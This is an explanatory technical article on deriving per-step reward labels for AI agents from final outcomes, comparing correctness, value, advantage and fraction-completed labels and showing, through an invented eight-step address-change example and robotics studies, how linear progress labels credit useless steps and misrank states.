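# Per-step reward labels for AI agents derived from final outcomes, and the accuracy of interpolated progress estimates

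## What a step label is supposed to measure

An AI agent carries out a task, such as browsing a website, repairing a program or moving a robot arm, by repeatedly acting and observing the result. The sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is a *trajectory* or *run*. The agent chooses its actions using its *policy*, which is usually a language model or a robot controller. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that actions followed by reward become more likely. In many agent tasks, the only reward is an *outcome reward*, a single score at the end of the run, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

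A *step label* is a number for one step or one state of a run. Developers use step labels as rewards in training and to train models that guide a search, where the agent considers several next actions and keeps those with the best scores. The practice began in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in model-written solutions to school problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels for the steps of harder problems. Human labels are expensive, so later work often computes step labels from the outcome instead.

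### One score for a long run

A *turn* is one response from the model and the environment's reply. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, puts typical runs at 10 to 30 turns for web browsing on the WebArena benchmark, 20 to over 100 for software repair on SWE-bench, and 50 to 100 or more for operating a desktop computer on OSWorld. The simplest training methods give all of these turns the same credit. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 makes a run fail, dozens of sensible actions after it receive the same penalty. In a successful run, a pointless click gets as much credit as the click that mattered. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a training method for search agents, says that useful exploration therefore gets too little credit and irrelevant actions get too much.

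Averaging over many runs eventually separates useful actions from useless ones, because useful actions turn up more often in successful runs, but it can take a lot of runs. The same action can get a 1 in one run and a 0 in the next because of what happens afterwards, and *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that this variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Zhang warns, however, that no universal law ties the variance to run length alone. *h1* (2025) finds a similar problem in a simplified model where a run succeeds only if every step is right. In such a model, an agent with 90% reliability per step would finish a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts, and every other attempt would get a 0. Real agents recover from many of their mistakes, so this looks more like a worst case than a forecast.

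There is a theoretical objection to this complaint. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from run totals is statistically no harder than learning from per-step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the run length. Their method uses least squares to fit a reward for each step so that the fitted rewards in each run add up to roughly its observed total. The proof assumes that the recorded runs adequately cover the states and actions that the improved policy will visit. For a given accuracy and coverage, the amount of data that their bound guarantees to be enough grows with the cube of the run length, so making runs ten times longer raises it a thousandfold. Still, the theorem explains why it may be possible to get step labels from outcomes, since the outcomes of many runs together contain the necessary information, even if each contains only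 a little.

### Outcome reward models and process reward models

Developers train two kinds of scoring model on such data. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole run succeeded, and a *process reward model* (PRM) learns to score individual steps. Both can produce a number at every step, so the number of scores doesn't distinguish them. As Uesato and colleagues define them, both models predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step and differ only in their training targets. The ORM's target at every step is the final result of the run, while the PRM's target is whether the steps so far are correct.

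An ORM's score in the middle of a run is therefore a forecast of success. If an agent picks each step to maximise that score, it maximises its estimated chance of eventually reaching the right answer, which is a different goal from avoiding mistakes. (The two can end up close in practice. Uesato and colleagues found, on school mathematics, that their ORMs' predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels that had served as training targets. They caution that this may be peculiar to the dataset.)

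In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prefers to call any model a PRM if its training loss uses per-step labels, even if those labels come from the outcomes of fresh continuations. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), a paper on a widely used training algorithm, uses a broader formal definition, under which an ORM is a trivial PRM whose only step is the entire run. The name PRM therefore doesn't specify which quantity a model's numbers represent, and researchers have used at least four.

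### Four quantities under overlapping names

The oldest kind of step label measures the *correctness* of the step. Lambert notes that human labels in mathematics record whether the step itself is right, not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction, using "PRM" for a model that judges the current step and "value model" for one that predicts future success. The two can disagree because a model can make a mistake and still reach the right answer, or reason correctly and then go wrong.

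*Value* is that chance of future success. For a state $s$ and a policy $\pi$,

$$V^\pi(s) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{start from } s \text{ and follow } \pi).$$

Writing $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the chance of success when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$, the *advantage* of the action is

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Since $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions the policy might choose, advantages in any one state average to zero. A positive advantage means a better move than the policy's usual one. Suppose also that every action has a fixed result and that the only reward comes at the end. If action $a_t$ takes the agent from state $s_{t-1}$ to state $s_t$, its advantage is then simply the change in value:

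$$A^\pi(s_{t-1},a_t) = V^\pi(s_t) - V^\pi(s_{t-1}).$$

On a live website, the same click may load a page or time out, so the change in value along a single run reflects both the action's advantage and luck.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues argue in *Rewarding Progress* (2024) that step rewards should be advantages, because a value score combines how good an action is with how good its starting state was. In their example, a search that ranks candidates by value keeps an action that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and discards one that raises it by 0.20, because the worse action started from the better state.

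The remaining quantity is the *fraction of the task completed*. *ProgRM* (2025), which trains agents to operate a phone app, defines progress as this fraction, a number from 0 to 1 for each state. For tasks with a known sequence of steps, *ProgressCompass* (2026), on reward models for robots, counts the completed steps and adds the progress within the current one. The fraction does not depend on the policy. A robot with a cup in its gripper has completed the same share of the task whether its controller is good or hopeless, though its chance of finishing is very different. Measuring the fraction does require knowing which steps the task needs, and *ProgRM* acknowledges that raw runs do not show the true fraction.

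Papers don't use terms consistently across these distinctions. Setlur and colleagues use "progress" for an advantage, *ProgRM* uses it for a fraction of the task, and robotics papers often call that fraction "value". *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) obtains its "values" by asking a model for the completion percentage of each video frame. *VICTR* (2026), another robotics paper, specifies that its "value" means progress on the task, not expected return.

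### Steps without a plain right or wrong

In mathematics, an annotator can often check whether a line follows from the one before, but agent actions usually can't be checked this way. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which scores steps by both their "promise" and their "progress", gives two examples from web browsing. An agent that clicks the wrong button can press the back button and lose almost nothing. An agent trying to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, which takes it away from its target but is necessary for the task. Zhang's survey adds the example of a search query, whose value depends on what the search returns.

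In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) stress the opposite danger, that an agent cannot undo some mistakes, such as sending a mistaken email or deleting a file. The two observations are compatible because they concern different actions, but together they pose a problem for any label limited to "correct" and "incorrect", since a harmless misclick and a deleted file would get the same mark.

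Fan and colleagues had people label 8,509 steps by tool-using agents. A correct step that advances the task gets +1, a neutral or exploratory step gets 0, and an incorrect or harmful step gets −1. Noticing and correcting an earlier error also gets +1. After an error, the steps that depend on it get −1 until the agent repairs the damage or moves on to something unrelated. Two experts labelling independently agreed on 89.1% of steps, which is decent, but they could consult official solutions and model-written reference labels. The researchers provided these because pilot studies had shown considerable ambiguity in the more complex tasks.

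Rubrics differ in how they score a step back. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, sorts the steps of correct solutions into five classes and rewards only the "useful" ones. One of the penalised classes is "reversion". So a step back may receive +1 under one rubric and a penalty under another. More careful annotation won't reconcile the two, because the rubrics define a good step differently.

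### An address change in eight steps

A small invented example shows the disagreement precisely. A customer asks an agent to change the delivery address on an order, and the agent succeeds in eight steps. Suppose every action has a fixed result, the orders page clearly shows which order is which, and the agent's policy has the values in the table. The value before the run begins is 0.50, so this policy succeeds in half of its attempts.

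| Step | Value after the step | Change in value |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Open the orders page | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| 2. Open the wrong order | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| 3. Go back | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| 4. Open the right order | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| 5. Open and close an irrelevant help page | 0.70 | 0 |
| 6. Open the address form | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 7. Type the address | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 8. Save | 1.00 | +0.10 |

The changes sum to 0.50, the final value minus the starting one (1 − 0.50), because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The numbers also fit the rule that advantages average to zero. If the two orders are the only things to click on the orders page, the policy must open the right one 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.55.

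Detours like steps 2 and 5 are common. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) trains a phone-operating agent on successful runs but filters out some individual steps, because such runs may still contain redundant, exploratory or counterproductive actions that the agent later corrects. In the successful runs that Fan and colleagues labelled, 3.8% to 14.0% of steps were incorrect, depending on the benchmark.

In a direct success, the agent takes only steps 1, 4, 6, 7 and 8. The value changes by +0.05, +0.15, +0.10, +0.10 and +0.10, again 0.50 in total. In a failed run, the agent takes steps 1, 4, 6 and 7, then cancels the order instead of saving. Cancellation is irreversible, so the value falls from 0.90 to 0. The changes are +0.05, +0.15, +0.10, +0.10 and −0.90, which sum to −0.50.

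Outcome-only training that subtracts the average success rate, 0.50, from each result gives +0.50 to every step of the eight-step run, including the wrong order and the help page. It gives −0.50 to every step of the failed run, although the first four are identical to the first four of the direct success. *ProgRM* criticises ORMs for this, since they can penalise valuable steps because the run later failed. More runs would correct these errors, but slowly. A trainer has to distinguish a 70% success rate from a 45% one to learn from outcomes that the right order is a better click than the wrong one, and it needs about thirty runs through each before the gap reaches twice its standard error.

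To calculate the fraction of the task completed, this example treats the five steps of the direct run as the required ones (*ProgRM* calls such steps *key steps*) and counts each as a fifth. The four quantities for the three other steps are as follows, with correctness on Fan and colleagues' scale from −1 to +1.

| Step | Correctness | Value after the step | Advantage | Fraction completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
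| 2. Open the wrong order | −1 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.2 |
| 3. Go back | +1 | 0.55 | +0.10 | 0.2 |
| 5. Open and close the help page | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4 |

These numbers are exact, not estimates, yet they rank the steps differently. The help page has the highest value of the three, but only because the agent strayed there after finding the right order. Going back has the highest advantage. The fraction completed is the same for opening the wrong order and going back, since neither brings the agent closer to the end of the list.

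Correctness and advantage agree in sign here, but that depends on the rubric and the policy. *SCOPE-RL*'s "reversion" class would penalize going back. Uesato and colleagues' instructions for mathematics count any step that the solver must undo to reach the solution as a major mistake, and everything after the first major mistake as incorrect. Under those instructions, steps 2 to 8 would all be incorrect, including the save that completes the job.

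A step's advantage also depends on the policy. If the policy always backed out of a wrong order immediately, but was otherwise unchanged from the orders page onwards, it would eventually open the right order. The orders page and the wrong order would then both have the same value as the right order, 0.70, so steps 2 and 3 would both have an advantage of zero. A human annotator would still mark them −1 and +1. Setlur and colleagues show more generally that when a policy is strong enough to succeed from anywhere, good and bad steps both have advantages near zero.

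The choice also matters when the label is used as a reward. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward without changing which policy is best, whereas rewarding each action by its $Q$ can favour a worse policy. The address change helps show why. If the reward for each step is the value after it, the direct run totals 3.95 and the eight-step run totals 5.65, so the agent gets more reward for the run that includes the wrong order and the help page. If the reward is the advantage, both runs total 0.50.

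## Labels computed from a step's position in the run

The simplest rules for turning a run's outcome into step labels ignore what the agent did at each step. They compute each label with one line of arithmetic from the outcome $R$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), the run's length $T$ and the step's number $t$. Because nobody knows $T$ until the run ends, these rules can only label finished runs. To score a run in progress, developers train a model to predict the labels from what the agent has seen and done so far.

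### Four rules

*Outcome copying* gives every step the result of the run and doesn't even use the step number:

$$y_t = R.$$

*Backward discounting* starts from the outcome at the last step and multiplies it by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each step further back:

$$y_t = \gamma^{T-t} R.$$

In a successful run, the labels rise towards 1. The value of $\gamma$ matters a lot in long runs. The first step of a 50-step success gets 0.006 if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 0.61 if it is 0.99.

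The *linear progress label* assumes that the agent moves towards the goal at a constant rate:

$$y_t = R \cdot \frac{t}{T}.$$

It rises from $1/T$ after the first step of a successful run to 1 after the last.

*Steps remaining*, or *time-to-go*, counts down to the end of a successful run, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

$$y_t = -(T-t).$$

The output ranges from $-(T-1)$ to 0, and developers often divide it by a constant to keep it between −1 and 0. The number of steps to success is undefined for a failed run, so failures need a separate rule, usually a large penalty.

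Here are the labels for the eight-step address change from the previous section, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Step | Copied outcome | Discounted | Linear | Steps remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Open the orders page | 1 | 0.48 | 0.125 | −7 |
| 2. Open the wrong order | 1 | 0.53 | 0.250 | −6 |
| 3. Go back | 1 | 0.59 | 0.375 | −5 |
| 4. Open the right order | 1 | 0.66 | 0.500 | −4 |
| 5. Open and close the help page | 1 | 0.73 | 0.625 | −3 |
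| 6. Open the address form | 1 | 0.81 | 0.750 | −2 |
| 7. Type the address | 1 | 0.90 | 0.875 | −1 |
| 8. Save | 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0 |

The linear label rises by 0.125 at every step, including the wrong order and the help page, whose true changes in value were −0.10 and 0. The discounted label also rises at these two steps, by 0.053 and 0.073. None of the formulas uses the content of a step, so replacing the help page with a useful click would leave the table unchanged.

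The failed run ended with the agent cancelling the order. Copying, discounting and the linear rule all multiply by the outcome, which is 0, so every step gets 0. The linear label for opening the right order is therefore 0.4 in the direct five-step success and 0 here. Scoring failure as −1 would improve the discounted labels slightly. The cancellation would correctly get the lowest label, −1, but typing the address, a good step, would get −0.9.

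### What the labels estimate

In reinforcement learning, the *return* is the total reward from some point to the end of a run. A state's value, in the general sense, is the average return from that state over everything the policy might do next. When the only reward is the final 1 or 0, copying the outcome to each step gives that step's return. The average of these labels over many runs through a state is the chance of success, $V^\pi(s)$, so a single label is an unbiased but very noisy sample of that chance. Discounted labels are also returns, in which a success counts for less the longer it takes.

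If every step has a reward of −1, the return from any point in a run is minus the number of steps remaining. After step 4 of the eight-step run, the agent took four more steps, so the return from there was exactly −4. In the direct run, it needed only three more steps from the same page, so the return was −3. Each count is one sample of how many further steps this policy takes from that page when it succeeds, and averaging over more successful runs gives a better estimate of the expected number.

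The linear label for a successful run looks similar if one subtracts 1:

$$\frac{t}{T} - 1 = -\frac{T-t}{T}.$$

This is a return in which each step subtracts $1/T$, so the penalty per step depends on the length of the whole run, including the steps already taken. In both successful runs, the agent has one step left after typing the address, so the steps-remaining label for that state is −1 in both. The linear rule gives the same state 0.8 in the direct run and 0.875 in the run with the detours, because one step is a smaller share of a longer run.

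Averaging doesn't remove this dependence, since the average still reflects how agents reached the state. When failed runs are included, the average of $R \cdot t/T$ in a state is the chance of success multiplied by the state's average position in successful runs. The state after typing the address has a 0.90 chance of success. If all successes took the direct route, the fraction completed there would be 0.8 and the average label would be 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72. A model that learned this average perfectly would predict neither the chance of success nor the fraction completed.

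### Uses in language models

Outcome copying is the usual practice in training language-model agents. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes the training algorithm GRPO and its successors as crediting a response by how its outcome compares with those of other attempts at the same task. Outcome reward models are also trained on copied outcomes, and the one that *ProgRM* uses for comparison was trained on 10,438 runs in a phone app.

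*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) uses whole runs to train a model of $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the chance of success after a given action. It runs the current policy several times on each task, so that the same states recur, and computes a target for each state and action from the rewards in those runs. The repeats matter because, if a state occurs in only one run and the only reward comes at the end, its undiscounted target is a copy of that run's outcome.

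The clearest use of the linear rule in language-model reasoning is a few years old. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, trained a model to guide a search through solutions to mathematics and science problems. They define the score $v_k$ of a partial solution recursively. A correct step closes part of the remaining gap to 1, and its share depends on how many steps are left:

$$v_k = v_{k-1} + \frac{1 - v_{k-1}}{m_k + 1}, \qquad v_0 = 0,$$

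where $m_k$ is the number of steps still needed after step $k$. For a correct solution with $K$ steps, they set $m_k = K - k$. The first step then adds $1/K$. The second adds $(1 - 1/K)/(K-1)$, which is again $1/K$, and so on, so that $v_k = k/K$. If a step is wrong, the sign of the added term flips and the number of steps still needed stays the same. A wrong third step in a five-step solution lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.25.

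They applied this formula to 11,554 science questions with written solutions, on the stated assumption that the solutions were reliable and concise. For mathematics, they instead used search trees to estimate how many steps were still needed. To get wrong steps for the science questions, they had a weak language model write continuations and treated all of them as incorrect. The resulting model came within 0.1 of its target on 69.3% of held-out samples. This figure measures how well the model reproduces the labels, not whether a solution's third step was worth as much as its second. Still, the assumption that steps are worth the same amount is more plausible here than for an agent's own runs, because someone who writes out a solution usually leaves out the dead ends.

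For agents, *ProgRM* describes $t/T$ as the naive approach and rejects it, because agents explore, take useless actions and make partial progress in runs that later fail. There seems to be no recent language-agent system that trains on plain $t/T$ labels, although a choice this simple could easily go unmentioned in a paper. Developers who want a progress score tend to ask another model for it. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate phones, has a language model count the sub-goals that a task needs, $N_{\text{nec}}$, and those the agent reached, $N_{\text{done}}$. The reward for the run is

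$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{done}}}{N_{\text{nec}}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{nec}}}{T}.$$

The judge also rates each action as necessary (+1), harmless but useless (0) or off course (−1), so the wrong order and the help page can get less credit than useful steps. Run length can still distort the total. If the judge treated the five steps of the direct address change as the sub-goals, the eight-step success would score 0.81. The failed run, which reached four of the five without a detour, would score 0.90, unless the judge decided that cancelling the order had undone those four.

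### Uses in robotics

Robot training data often consist of demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Position in a demonstration is a more natural measure of progress than position in an agent's own attempt. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that many methods assume that later states in a successful demonstration are closer to completion. Lee and colleagues were already using demonstration time as a proxy for progress in 2021.

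In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use $p_t = t/T$ as the target for frame $t$ of an expert demonstration. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins, split each target between the two nearest bins, and train a model to predict this distribution. The progress score is the average of the predicted distribution. They consider such labels easy to obtain for expert demonstrations but ill-defined for failed attempts. Their model learns from failed attempts through comparisons between runs.

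Some operators keep recording for several frames after the task is done, which makes $T$ too large. Liang and colleagues therefore checked ten runs from each data source to find where the task actually ended. Without such a correction, in a 100-frame recording with 20 idle frames at the end, the finished task would be labeled 0.8, and the label would rise to 1 while the robot stood still.

The robot policy π\*0.6 uses steps remaining. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, start from a success or failure label for each run and define the reward as

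$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful run} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed run} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step,}\end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. They use no discount, though they note that one could easily be added. The return in a successful run is then minus the number of steps left. In a failed run it is $-(T-t) - C_{\text{fail}}$, so, taken literally, the labels of the failed address change would rise by 1 per step towards the cancellation. The size of the penalty makes that rise negligible.

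They also rescale the values to lie between −1 and 0 by dividing by the maximum run length for the task, rather than by each run's own length. If the longest address change on record took 20 steps, the state after typing the address would get −0.05 in both of the successful runs above, whereas the linear rule gives it a different value in each.

The value model learns to predict the observed return of each run, as a distribution over 201 bins. In any one successful run, its targets rise by the same amount at every step, just like linear labels. If those targets were used as the values, every advantage would be zero, because each action would get a reward of −1 and bring the end exactly one step closer. The useful information comes from fitting one model to many runs. A state that usually needs many more steps gets a low prediction even when one lucky run finished quickly from there, so an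 action that leads into it lowers the prediction. In the runs that Amin and colleagues plot, the predictions fall at visible mistakes.

The researchers' estimate reflects the performance of whoever collected the data, at first human operators and later a mixture of people and successive versions of the policy. The researchers acknowledge that more elaborate estimators would be better in principle, but they found this one simple and highly reliable. The full training method more than doubled hourly completions on some of the hardest tasks, such as folding varied laundry and making espresso. It also included human corrections and practice by the robot, so the gain can't be attributed to the choice of label.

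### Normalised time against time-to-go

Zhong and Lee (2026), in *Progress Predicts Policy*, use both kinds of label in one system, and their reason for switching is the best documented case against dividing by $T$. Their robot learns a score for each state and chooses its movements from the direction in which the score rises. For most tasks the target is normalised time, shifted to run from −1 to 0. For one task, straightening a plush doll on a table, they use absolute time-to-go:

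$$p_t = -\frac{T-t}{T_u},$$

where $T_u$ is the length of the median demonstration and is the same for every run.

The 150 doll demonstrations last from 5.9 to 53.0 seconds, with a median of 24.9. Most of the variation comes from the starting pose. In 40 demonstrations the doll already lies face up and the operator only pushes it into place, which takes about 17 seconds. In the other 110, the operator must first flip it over, and the whole run takes about 28 seconds. If the final push takes equally long in both cases, a face-up doll with 17 seconds to go has a normalised time of 0 in a push-only run, which is just starting, but 0.39 in a run with a flip, which is already 11 seconds in. Its time-to-go label is about −0.7 in both.

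The experiments don't show whether the switch improved the robot. With time-to-go labels, the robot straightened the doll in 9 of 12 trials, against 7 of 12 for a policy that only imitated the operators. But the imitation policy used no progress labels, and Zhong and Lee treat the difference as preliminary.

Zhong and Lee tested how much progress labels help with control, on simulated tasks with normalised time. A score trained only on those labels ordered the states of the demonstrations almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.99. Yet a robot that followed the score's direction of increase succeeded in 1 of 2,000 attempts. The labels give the order of the recorded states but put almost no constraint on the score for movements that nobody demonstrated. When Zhong and Lee also trained the score so that its direction of increase matched the operators' movements, the robot worked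 far better. Once they matched the training schedules, removing the progress labels did not consistently hurt performance.

The labels were more useful for monitoring. Five seconds into an attempt, the score distinguished attempts that would succeed from those that would fail with an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.56 for a system trained without the labels. But in 30% of the failed attempts, the score came within a tenth of the "finished" label at some point. Zhong and Lee warn that such a model may learn an "arm clock", estimating elapsed time from the arm's motion without using information about the objects.

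### Why the rules persist

The alternatives take more labor or compute, and for agents they are sometimes unavailable. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) says that human labelling of agent steps is prohibitively expensive and that reward models trained for one domain often fail to transfer to others. Estimating each step's value from fresh continuations requires restoring the environment to its state after that step. *ProgRM* points out that phone and computer environments rely on heavy simulators and often can't restore a state quickly. Even where restoring works, eight continuations from each step of a 50-step run would add 400 partial runs.

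Position rules need no rollouts, annotators or resets. They only require counting the steps or frames in a recording, so they work on data that someone else collected years ago. This matters for a collection like the one behind *ROBOMETER*, which has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, because no one can restart a robot in another laboratory from the middle of an old video.

Errors in these rules are also hard to detect. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), which trains agents on progress estimates made in hindsight, notes that progress has no objective ground truth in tasks that report only an outcome. A developer who trains on $t/T$ can measure how well the model fits $t/T$, but may mistake a good fit for an accurate estimate of progress.

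### When the linear label is accurate

The linear label equals the fraction of the task completed if every step adds exactly $1/T$, which rules out unnecessary steps and steps that undo earlier work. The direct address change meets this condition, but only because of the choice in the previous section to count each of its five steps as a fifth of the task. Measuring progress by time or difficulty would give the steps different weights, and the linear label would no longer match the fraction completed.

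Comparing states across runs also requires the runs to have similar lengths. If every successful run of a task takes $L$ steps, then $t/T = 1 - (T-t)/L$, and the linear rule ranks states exactly by how few steps remain. In the doll demonstrations, run lengths can differ even when the operator wastes no steps and loses no progress. A run that starts with the doll face-up is shorter because part of the work is already done, and the operator can push the doll straight into place.

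The conditions are stricter for some uses of the labels than for others. Ranking the states within one run requires only that progress rises at every step. Rewarding the change in the label also requires every step to make the same amount of progress, because each step earns $1/T$ regardless of what it achieved. Training a model on many runs further requires the runs to have similar lengths, or the model will receive conflicting targets for the same state.

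Even when all the conditions are met, the label generally doesn't equal the chance of success. For example, after the first step of the direct address change, the linear label is 0.2 and the chance of success is 0.55. The two could match only for a policy that starts with almost no chance of success and gains the same amount with every step.

Concise written solutions and demonstrations by experienced operators from a fixed starting position probably come closest to meeting these conditions. An agent's own successful runs are less likely to meet them because they often include detours.

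## How linear progress labels misrank states and credit useless steps

### The same credit for every step

A trainer can turn progress labels into step rewards by taking the change in the label over a fixed number of steps, $H$. In a successful run with linear labels, that change is

$$\frac{t+H}{T} - \frac{t}{T} = \frac{H}{T}.$$

The step number $t$ cancels, so every part of the run earns the same reward. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that fold clothes, derives this result and concludes that the raw labels cannot distinguish actions that improve the state of the cloth from actions that stall or undo earlier work.

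Each step in the eight-step address change therefore earns 0.125 when $H$ is 1, and a larger $H$ only multiplies this constant. When $H$ is 2, opening the wrong order and going back together earn 0.25, even though they return the agent to the page where it started.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, reports that Claude Opus 5 sometimes took more than 50 steps irrelevant to any subgoal in runs where it completed every subgoal. Linear progress labels would give 50 such steps in a 200-step run a quarter of the total credit.

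The reward varies between runs only through $T$. Each step of the direct five-step run gets a reward of 0.2. If a trainer pools the 13 steps of both runs and keeps the five with the highest reward, all five come from the direct run. The trainer therefore keeps the step that opened the orders page, which raised the chance of success by only 0.05, and drops the long run's click on the right order, which raised it by 0.15. The reward simply favors short runs. This has some use, since the long run wasted three steps, but it doesn't identify which three. A run can also be short because the task started half done, as when the doll already lay face up in Zhong and Lee's demonstrations.

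*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) defines progress after each step as the share of a task's subgoals that a reviewer can verify at that point. This score stays the same after a useless step and falls when the agent leaves a correct state or overwrites a valid input. Linear labels in a successful run rise at every step, including these.

### Several labels for one state

Comparing states from different runs introduces a separate error. In the long address change, the agent is on the orders page after steps 1 and 3, so the page gets labels of 0.125 and 0.375. In the direct run, it gets 0.20. The page and the agent's chances of success are the same on all three visits.

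As a result, the labels misrank some pairs of states. The long run's label for the wrong order's page is 0.25, which is higher than the direct run's label for the orders page, although the agent is worse off on the wrong order's page. When the agent closes the help page in the long run, it returns to the right order's page, which is labeled 0.625. The address form is one step further on, but its label in the direct run is only 0.60.

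Real tasks can produce much wider gaps. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models trained for a robot that folds T-shirts. How long the robot needs to flatten a shirt depends on how it was lying at the start, and the paper reports that the same fully flattened state can get a time label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

Zhao and colleagues list the usual causes of this variation in demonstrations: operators work at different speeds, pause for different lengths of time and recover from slips in different ways. They worry that a model trained on such labels will fit the variation using whatever cues happen to correlate with it, such as the texture of the cloth or the speed of the arm. The concern is plausible, but they don't test it.

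### Partial progress in failed runs

The linear formula labels every step of a failed run 0, and many pipelines discard failed runs altogether. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) describes discarding them as routine when training language-model agents. *ProgRM* points out that an agent can make partial progress before it fails, which the labels don't record.

How much a check of the final result misses depends on the task. Tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* average 9.2 subgoals, each dependent on the ones before it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that such a check gives the same zero to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a small manual check of 20 coding-agent runs, in which at most 24% of the steps in unsuccessful runs were mistakes. The remaining steps weren't necessarily useful, but giving them all a zero is too harsh if the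 label is meant to measure the fraction of the task completed.

If a label measures the chance of success, labeling every step of a failed run 0 is less wrong than it seems. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated that chance along 60 failed coding runs, most of them about 100 steps long. The median chance at the start was 0.58. The decisive step came at a median of 27% of the way through, and the point of no return came a median of 19 steps later. From then on, 0 is the correct label. But nine of the runs still had a chance until the last step, when the agent submitted its work or ran out of budget, so 0 is the wrong label for almost all of their steps.

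### Repaired mistakes in successful runs

Training only on successes avoids the zeros but introduces a selection effect. A harmful action gets into the data only if the agent recovered from it, and then it gets the same credit as every other step.

The address change shows how strong this effect can be. On the orders page, the policy clicks the wrong order 60% of the time and still succeeds in 45% of those cases, so 27% of all visits combine a wrong click with success. It clicks the right order 40% of the time and succeeds in 70% of those cases, or 28% of all visits. Among the successes, the wrong click is therefore almost as common as the right one. The data no longer include the 33% of visits in which the wrong click led to failure, which were the evidence against that click.

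An irreversible mistake, such as cancelling the order, never appears in a successful run, so a model trained only on successful runs has no label for the resulting page. It scores that page by extrapolating from pages that look similar. If the cancellation notice resembles the confirmation for a saved address, the score could be close to 1.

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,156 robot runs on two warehouse-style tasks and counted the mistakes that were repaired. All the runs ended in success, and annotators marked errors such as empty grasps and dropped objects.

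| Source of the runs | Runs | Runs with a marked mistake |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parcel handling, human operators | 1,953 | 18 (0.9%) |
| Bottle scanning, human operators | 959 | 66 (6.9%) |
| Bottle scanning, robot policy with human corrections | 244 | 179 (73.4%) |

In the bottle task, the marked errors cover 22,002 frames, and a linear label would rise on every one of them. The last two rows, from the same task and the same robot, support the previous section's point that linear labels suit skilled demonstrations better than a policy's own runs. (The people in the last row intervened because something was going wrong, so the runs of a policy working alone might contain fewer mistakes among its successes, since nobody would rescue it.)

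One response is to remove the affected runs. Chen and colleagues had annotators mark serious mistakes, such as hitting the table hard, and left those recordings out of the training set. This stops the labels from crediting those mistakes, but it also leaves the model with no real examples of losing progress.

### Whether the errors average out

If a model minimises squared error, its best prediction for any input is the average of the labels that came with that input. The same is true of binary cross-entropy, which *ProgRM* uses. Training on thousands of runs therefore smooths out wrong labels only if their errors cancel in that average. The following table gives the averages for a model that gets only the current page, trained on the long and the direct address change.

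| Page | Labels | Average | Fraction completed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Orders page | 0.125, 0.375, 0.20 | 0.233 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Wrong order | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Right order | 0.50, 0.625, 0.40 | 0.508 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Address form | 0.75, 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Address typed | 0.875, 0.80 | 0.838 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Saved | 1, 1 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Averaging helps a lot. Visiting the help page now earns nothing, because the agent is on the same page before and after the visit. Opening the wrong order earns 0.017 instead of 0.125, but the sign is still wrong. The model scores the wrong order slightly above the orders page, so it rewards the mistake and penalises going back.

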